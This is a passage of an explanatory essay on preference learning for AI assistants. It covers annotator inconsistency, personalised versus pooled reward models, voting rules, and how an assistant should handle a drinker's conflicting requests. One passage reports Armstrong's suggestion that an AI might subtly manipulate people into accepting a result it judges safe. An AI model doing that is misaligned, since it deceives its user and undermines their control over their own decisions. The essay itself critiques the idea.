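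Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because the more consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter removed a more permissive group along with the noise. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

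Asking people to confirm their choices may not help much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators didn't notice when researchers swapped their preferences for the opposite ones. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard quality measures.

### Groups and individuals as units

Several methods model units smaller than the whole pool of respondents. A clustering method assumes a few types of people, each with its own reward function, and can fit these functions by expectation-maximisation, as with the mouse data. A latent-variable method instead describes each user by a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input.

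Both approaches use data from everyone to interpret a few choices by one person. Suppose 60% of people usually prefer concise answers and 40% usually prefer detailed ones, and each type picks its favourite 80% of the time. After a new user picks one concise answer, the probability that they belong to the first type is 0.48/0.56, or 86%. After three in a row, it is 99%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to make this kind of inference about a new person directly from a few comparisons.

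The measured gains are modest so far. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a reward model that adapts to each user on data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and PRISM. With 8 billion parameters, the model beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.77% and the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model by 1.04%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests personalization alone, using pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit a particular user. Leading reward models struggled with these pairs. A reward model's score on the test also predicted how good a chatbot's answers were when the chatbot relied on that model.

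A company can act on such rewards without a separate chatbot for every user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes one option, in which a shared chatbot writes several answers and the user's own reward model picks one.

Better data would help show which unit of agency fits. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which shows how much people disagree about a given prompt. Languages other than English account for 66% of its comparisons. Its designers deliberately made the candidate answers differ, because chatbots' usual answers are too similar to give people with different tastes much to disagree about. Some respondents would still need to judge the same answers twice to distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering.

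### Choosing the voting rule openly

Another remedy keeps the population as the unit but chooses the rule for combining its members. With the three answers from before, the rules give different results:

| Rule | Answer given |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model fitted to individual votes | B every time |
| Majority vote on each pair, then the Bradley–Terry model | A every time |
| Nash learning from human feedback | A every time |
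| Proportional representation | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat in more than half of comparisons. Here A alone meets this condition. For the three friends whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the solution would be to choose each kind of evening a third of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops the proportional approach, in which each group's share of the answers should match its share of the population.

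An analyst can also keep the reward function and change how it is fitted. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighting the comparisons differently can make the Bradley–Terry model respect unanimous preferences, and follow the majority on every pair when the majorities form a consistent ranking. In the example, this weighting would put A first. None of these rules would favor the Pell Grant information on its merits, because votes don't measure how much it matters to those who need it.

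### When pooling works better

The case for pooling is strongest when each person supplies little data. Suppose 85% of people usually prefer one of two answers, and everyone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. Predicting that every user prefers the majority's answer is correct for 85% of them, while going by a single vote from each is correct for only 80%. If a user votes against the majority, there is a 59% chance that the vote was a slip and they usually prefer the majority's answer. But with three votes from each user, going by the answer they picked most often is correct for 90%.

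People may also share standards for a good answer even when their circumstances differ. The study that asked people to judge answers twice fitted a single model to everyone, with the same weights on features such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people whose data it hadn't seen. If people repeat such preferences 74% of the time and are all equally consistent, a perfect model could reach roughly 85%, so personal weights could add about 12 points at most. This limit is uncertain because the 74% figure comes from 46 repeated judgements.

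Privacy is another reason to pool preferences, because a pooled reward model can use anonymous votes, while a personal one needs a record that links a person's choices over time. Users also don't always prefer personalized answers. When the chatbots in the same study used personal memories wherever possible, people preferred those answers 35% of the time and answers written without memories 49% of the time.

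However, the two approaches err differently. Relying on individual records produces errors that are spread across users and become rarer as each person supplies more votes. In the example with an 85% majority, the pooled model is wrong for the same 15% of people every time, and collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't change that.

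## Noise or competing principals: whose preferences should be served

Choosing a unit of agency tends to settle both what produces the behaviour and which parties' wishes an assistant or policy-maker should serve. Those parties are its principals. A craving can be a subagent in the best predictive model without being a principal, much as an alarm company studies burglars but doesn't work for them. Conversely, a heavy smoker's wish to stop may hardly affect what they do, and still be the wish they most want others to respect.

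Suppose the drinker has an AI assistant that places their orders. At 6 p.m. the drinker asks it to block alcohol orders until morning, and at 11 p.m. asks it to lift the block. A model with a planner in charge at 6 and a craving self in charge at 11 predicts both requests, and a model of one hyperbolic discounter whose reward function never changes predicts them equally well. If a drink is worth 2.5 when drunk and −4 the next morning, and 6 p.m., 11 p.m. and the morning are successive steps, the discounter values the drink at 2.5/2 − 4/3 = −0.08 at 6 and 2.5 − 4/2 = +0.5 at 11. Either model would help the assistant foresee the second request, but knowing which is correct wouldn't show whether to grant it.

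An assistant that always follows the latest instruction isn't neutral. The request to lift the block always comes second, so the assistant always grants it, and the person at 6 p.m. can never set a block that lasts until 11.

### Serving the reflective self

The best argument for keeping the block is that the person's 6 p.m. request was specifically about 11 p.m., and they made it while thinking about the next morning as well as the drink. At 11 p.m. they are probably thinking mostly about the drink.

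Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, discuss a very similar case, in which someone prefers one option in advance and the other when the time comes. Some people trust the earlier choice, because choosing at a distance avoids triggering a lapse of self-control. Others trust the later one, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't settle this dispute.

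Choosing early doesn't guarantee a detached choice, either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch. A drinker who asks for a block while still hung over might make the opposite mistake and assume that they will feel just as averse to alcohol at 11.

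The reflective self may also be a poor guide to the person's own values. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit compares the conscious, narrating part of the mind to a rider on an elephant. He suspects that the rider spends much of its effort keeping track of social rules and justifying the person's conduct. An assistant that listened only to the rider might therefore learn society's norms better than the person's own values. The 6 p.m. request could come from concern for health or from wanting to look like someone who doesn't drink on weekdays. Kulveit calls his picture of the mind a best guess, but the concern doesn't depend on its details.

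### Correcting errors to reach "true" preferences

Many behavioural economists try to avoid choosing between selves by asking what the person would choose if they made no errors. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, want policies to make people better off as judged by themselves. They describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls reconstructing these error-free preferences "preference purification".

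Purification is convincing when there is an independent standard of error. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can call that a mistake without a theory of the self. There is no such standard for judging the 11 p.m. request. "Complete self-control" does not provide one, because self-control means keeping to a plan, and the analyst must already have decided that the 6 p.m. plan is the person's own.

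Infante and colleagues argue that the approach assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They doubt that people contain such an agent. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to give it up, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at \$3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which valuation is wrong.

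They make the point more generally with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if no calculation shows how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may find no overall reason to choose one over the other, and he can then take the more prominent one without breaking any principle of reasoning. Removing Joe's errors would therefore not reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

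Infante and colleagues question whether the inner agent could simply be system 2. They argue that system 2 evolved later, as an addition to automatic processes that already worked, and may mainly support those processes when they run into difficulty. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Their criticism also applies to statistical versions of purification. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They propose fitting a model in which people distort probabilities, then removing the distortion. This method would correct the pattern known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain \$500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$2.5 million, an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing,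 but they also prefer a 10% chance of \$2.5 million to an 11% chance of \$500,000. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences. The fitted model explains them by giving the step from 99% to 100% more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. But the people in these studies know the probabilities, because the question states them. The fact that they choose as if they had false beliefs isn't evidence that they have any.

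Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences needn't come from a flawless reasoner inside the person. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone wouldn't settle the drinker's case, since dropping either request would remove the inconsistency. Hausman's position is more cautious than the one under attack, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'*. He supports purification for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using it to steer people.

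Infante and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Economists could "regularise" inconsistent choices, adjusting them to fit a useful model without claiming to have found what the person really wants, much as a labour economist assigns one home address to a worker who has two. Or they could use Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion and respect people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. People who know that their choices vary with context might still want others to respect those choices. That seems to favour lifting the block, but the 6 p.m. request was a choice too, and the assistant can't respect both.

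### Counting only choices that no self would reverse

Bernheim and Rangel separate the options on a menu from the "ancillary conditions" under which the person chooses, such as the time or how the options are presented. They say that option $x$ is unambiguously chosen over option $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the conditions.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. the drinker ranks no drink first, beer second and whisky third, and at 11 p.m. ranks beer first, whisky second and no drink third. Then beer $P^*$ whisky, because the person never takes whisky when beer is on offer. $P^*$ doesn't rank drinking against abstaining, so the criterion doesn't settle whether the assistant should lift the block. But it implies that if alcohol is to be available, beer should be.

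$P^*$ can never contain a cycle. If it ranked no drink over beer, beer over whisky and whisky over no drink, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, yet would have to end up with one. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can give more verdicts without sometimes overruling a choice. Because $P^*$ uses only choices, the assistant needn't decide whether the drinker is one agent or several. Green and Hojman's welfare bounds, by contrast, rely on the conflicting preferences an analyst has inferred.

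The obvious objection is that the criterion gives no guidance when people most want advice. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful". Bernheim and Rangel accept that some ambiguity will remain, but they let analysts exclude choices they have good reason to distrust. If the assistant excluded requests made during a craving, only the 6 p.m. request would count, and the block would stay. However, deciding that a craving disqualifies a request is a form of purification, so it too needs a standard of error.

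The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a condition of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, because a meal is a different experience for a hungry person, whoever orders it. A craving affects the experience of a drink as well as the choice. If the analyst treats it like hunger, accepting a drink during a craving no longer conflicts with refusing one when calm, and the drinker's 100 evenings may contain no reversals. But the two requests to the assistant would still conflict, provided the drinker expected the craving when they asked for the block, because both requests would then concern the same drink in the same state.

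### Giving every part a share

If the drinker consists of several agents, the assistant could treat them as it would treat several people. A commenter on Kulveit's essay thinks this would be good news, because serving several agents isn't too hard once somebody has found a fair way to divide the benefits. This approach might also lead to better outcomes than a simple yes or no. For example, the assistant could allow beer on Fridays and block all alcohol on other nights.

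The shares are difficult to measure. If the assistant weights the planner's −2.94 and the craving self's +2.94 by their time in charge, the total is −1.18, and the assistant should keep the block. But those values hold only if both selves have a precision of 1. If the craving self's precision is 0.4, the same behaviour implies that a drink is worth 7.36 to it. The total is then +0.15, and the assistant should lift the block.

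If the assistant instead judges strength of feeling by how insistently the drinker asks, it will favor the most insistent part. The drinker may ask for the block once and then ask ten times to lift it. If the tenth request succeeds, the drinker also learns that persistence works. Kulveit warns that an AI system can also give different parts a voice through the questions it asks. A system that chooses its questions can therefore largely determine the answers it gets, since "Would you like a beer?" and "Do you still want a clear head tomorrow?" may get answers from different parts.

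Another problem with equal shares is that the number of parts depends on how the analyst describes them. Dividing the craving into a wish for alcohol and a wish for company gives it two shares instead of one.

Gordon Worley has argued that the mind is one process with inconsistent preferences, not a collection of subagents. On his account, a subagent is like an actor's mask that expresses some of a person's preferences and hides the rest. Wearing different masks can help people notice wishes they usually ignore, and Worley accepts that many people benefit from thinking this way. But he compares subagents to the epicycles of old astronomy, which gave correct predictions without being the simplest explanation.

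His case relies mainly on introspection and simplicity, so it is unlikely to persuade someone whose experience is different. But it shows why predicting behavior well isn't enough to justify giving a subagent a share. If the craving self is a mask, giving it a share means giving some weight to the person's wish for a drink, and an assistant can do that without treating anyone else as a principal. The assistant still has to settle the conflict, even if it is only grinding gears.

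### Serving the person's own way of settling conflicts

People often have views about their own conflicts, such as "I don't want cravings to decide for me". Stuart Armstrong's proposal for AI systems gives these views a formal role. It starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations in one respect while holding everything else fixed, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models instead of their behaviour, because behaviour alone can't identify preferences. The system would fill gaps with short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up, weighting each by its strength.

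Meta-preferences, or preferences about one's preferences, change those weights. Suppose relief from the craving counts +4 and the bad morning −3. The sum is +1, so the assistant should lift the block. If a wish not to be ruled by cravings halves the weight on relief, the sum becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the block stays. A meta-preference doesn't automatically override the craving, since a vague wish to be disciplined might reduce the weight on relief by only a tenth, leaving the sum positive.

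Armstrong's method produces a utility function for a person at or around a given time, which is awkward for someone whose preferences change between 6 and 11. He notes that a short period gives too much weight to momentary urges, while a long one leaves more room for drift or manipulation. The choice of period could therefore decide the drinker's case. He also admits that the method constructs its result, and that people tend to reject any account of their "real" preferences that a machine imposes on them. He suggests that the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting a safe result. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the system less, which seems right, especially for an assistant whose user asked for help with self-control.

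Kulveit distinguishes four things that "aligning" an AI system with a conflicted person could mean. They lead to different kinds of trouble with the block:

| What the assistant follows | How it would handle the 11 p.m. request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person's outputs, without asking questions | Learn from what the person has approved of before | Only the winner of the inner conflict has a voice |
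| The person's outputs, including answers to questions | Ask what they want now | The timing and wording of the question can decide the answer |
| The whole process, including how the parts reach a decision | Model the conflict and predict how the person would settle it | With more time to think, some parts may gain influence faster than others |
| What the person wants the assistant to do | Work out what role they want it to play | There may be more than one stable answer |

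The last difficulty arises in the drinker's case. At both 6 p.m. and 11 p.m., the person wants an assistant that follows the instruction they give at that hour, so each self approves of the arrangement that serves it. The first two options also tend to merge in practice, because an assistant that learns from approval can act in ways that draw approval from a particular part of the person.

Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart* that several models can fit the same physical human and imply different wants, with no single correct one for the assistant to find. He thinks more than one can be acceptable, and that an AI system should choose between them partly by learning how people want to be modelled. For example, one drinker may want the assistant to treat their cravings as symptoms of an illness, while another may find that insulting and prefer to be treated as someone who sometimes changes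 their mind.

This approach is circular, since the assistant needs some model of the drinker to find out how they want to be modelled. Steiner accepts this and doesn't claim to have a complete method. He lists learning such higher-order preferences, and turning them into changes in the system, among the unsolved problems. When reasonable models of a person give sharply different answers about what is good for them, he treats the difference as a reason for caution, and would not have the system pick the model that predicts the most benefit.

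### What the assistant could do at 11 p.m.

At 6 p.m., the assistant has its best chance to ask what it should do if the drinker later wants the block lifted. The drinker might ask it to refuse, to wait half an hour, or to allow one beer if friends come round. At 11 p.m., it can then apply the rule the drinker chose for this situation and explain how to change it for future evenings.

The person at 6 p.m. still sets that rule, so the assistant should also ask about it at other times, including late on an evening without a craving. If the drinker also supports the rule at breakfast and on calm nights, the case for enforcing it is much stronger. If they usually wake up annoyed that the assistant refused, their reflective self no longer clearly favours the rule.

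If the drinker never said what should happen, a short delay and a reminder of the earlier request seem better than either a flat refusal or immediate obedience. A delay does little harm if the reason is a good one, such as unexpected guests, and some cravings will pass in the meantime. Hausman and Welch, whose objection to nudges Infante and colleagues discuss, argue that exploiting people's psychological weaknesses, unlike rational persuasion, doesn't leave them in control of their decisions. By this standard, an open reminder is better than quietly hiding the beer at the bottom of the list. People who are physically dependent on alcohol are an exception, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous for them.

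### When a partner shares the account

The drinker's partner is a principal whichever model of the drinker is correct. The partner never asked for a block and may want to order wine with dinner, so the assistant should apply the block only to the drinker's orders if it can tell the two people apart. If it can't, it may mistake a request from the partner to lift the block at 11 p.m. for a change of mind by the drinker.

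The partner has a say in how the couple spend shared money, so the assistant could reasonably refuse to buy drink from the joint budget if the couple had agreed on that. But this doesn't entitle the partner to forbid the drinker to buy a beer with the drinker's own money. If the drinker alone asked for the block, the drinker alone should be able to change it, though the partner can still object to the cost.

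Giving every subagent an equal vote could give people more influence over shared decisions because they are conflicted. The planner and the partner could keep the block by outvoting the craving self two to one. But when the couple chose a film, the planner and the craving self would probably agree, so the drinker would outvote the partner two to one because of a conflict about alcohol. The assistant can avoid this by giving each person one vote and settling conflicts within a person separately.

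The drinker may have asked for the block at 6 p.m. because they imagined their partner's disappointment. Kulveit suggests that many individual preferences are really preferences for fitting in with other people, based on a mental simulation of what those people want. He proposes learning from a group of closely interacting people together, since one person's actions may not show whose wishes lie behind them. Here the assistant could ask the partner, who might not mind the drinking.
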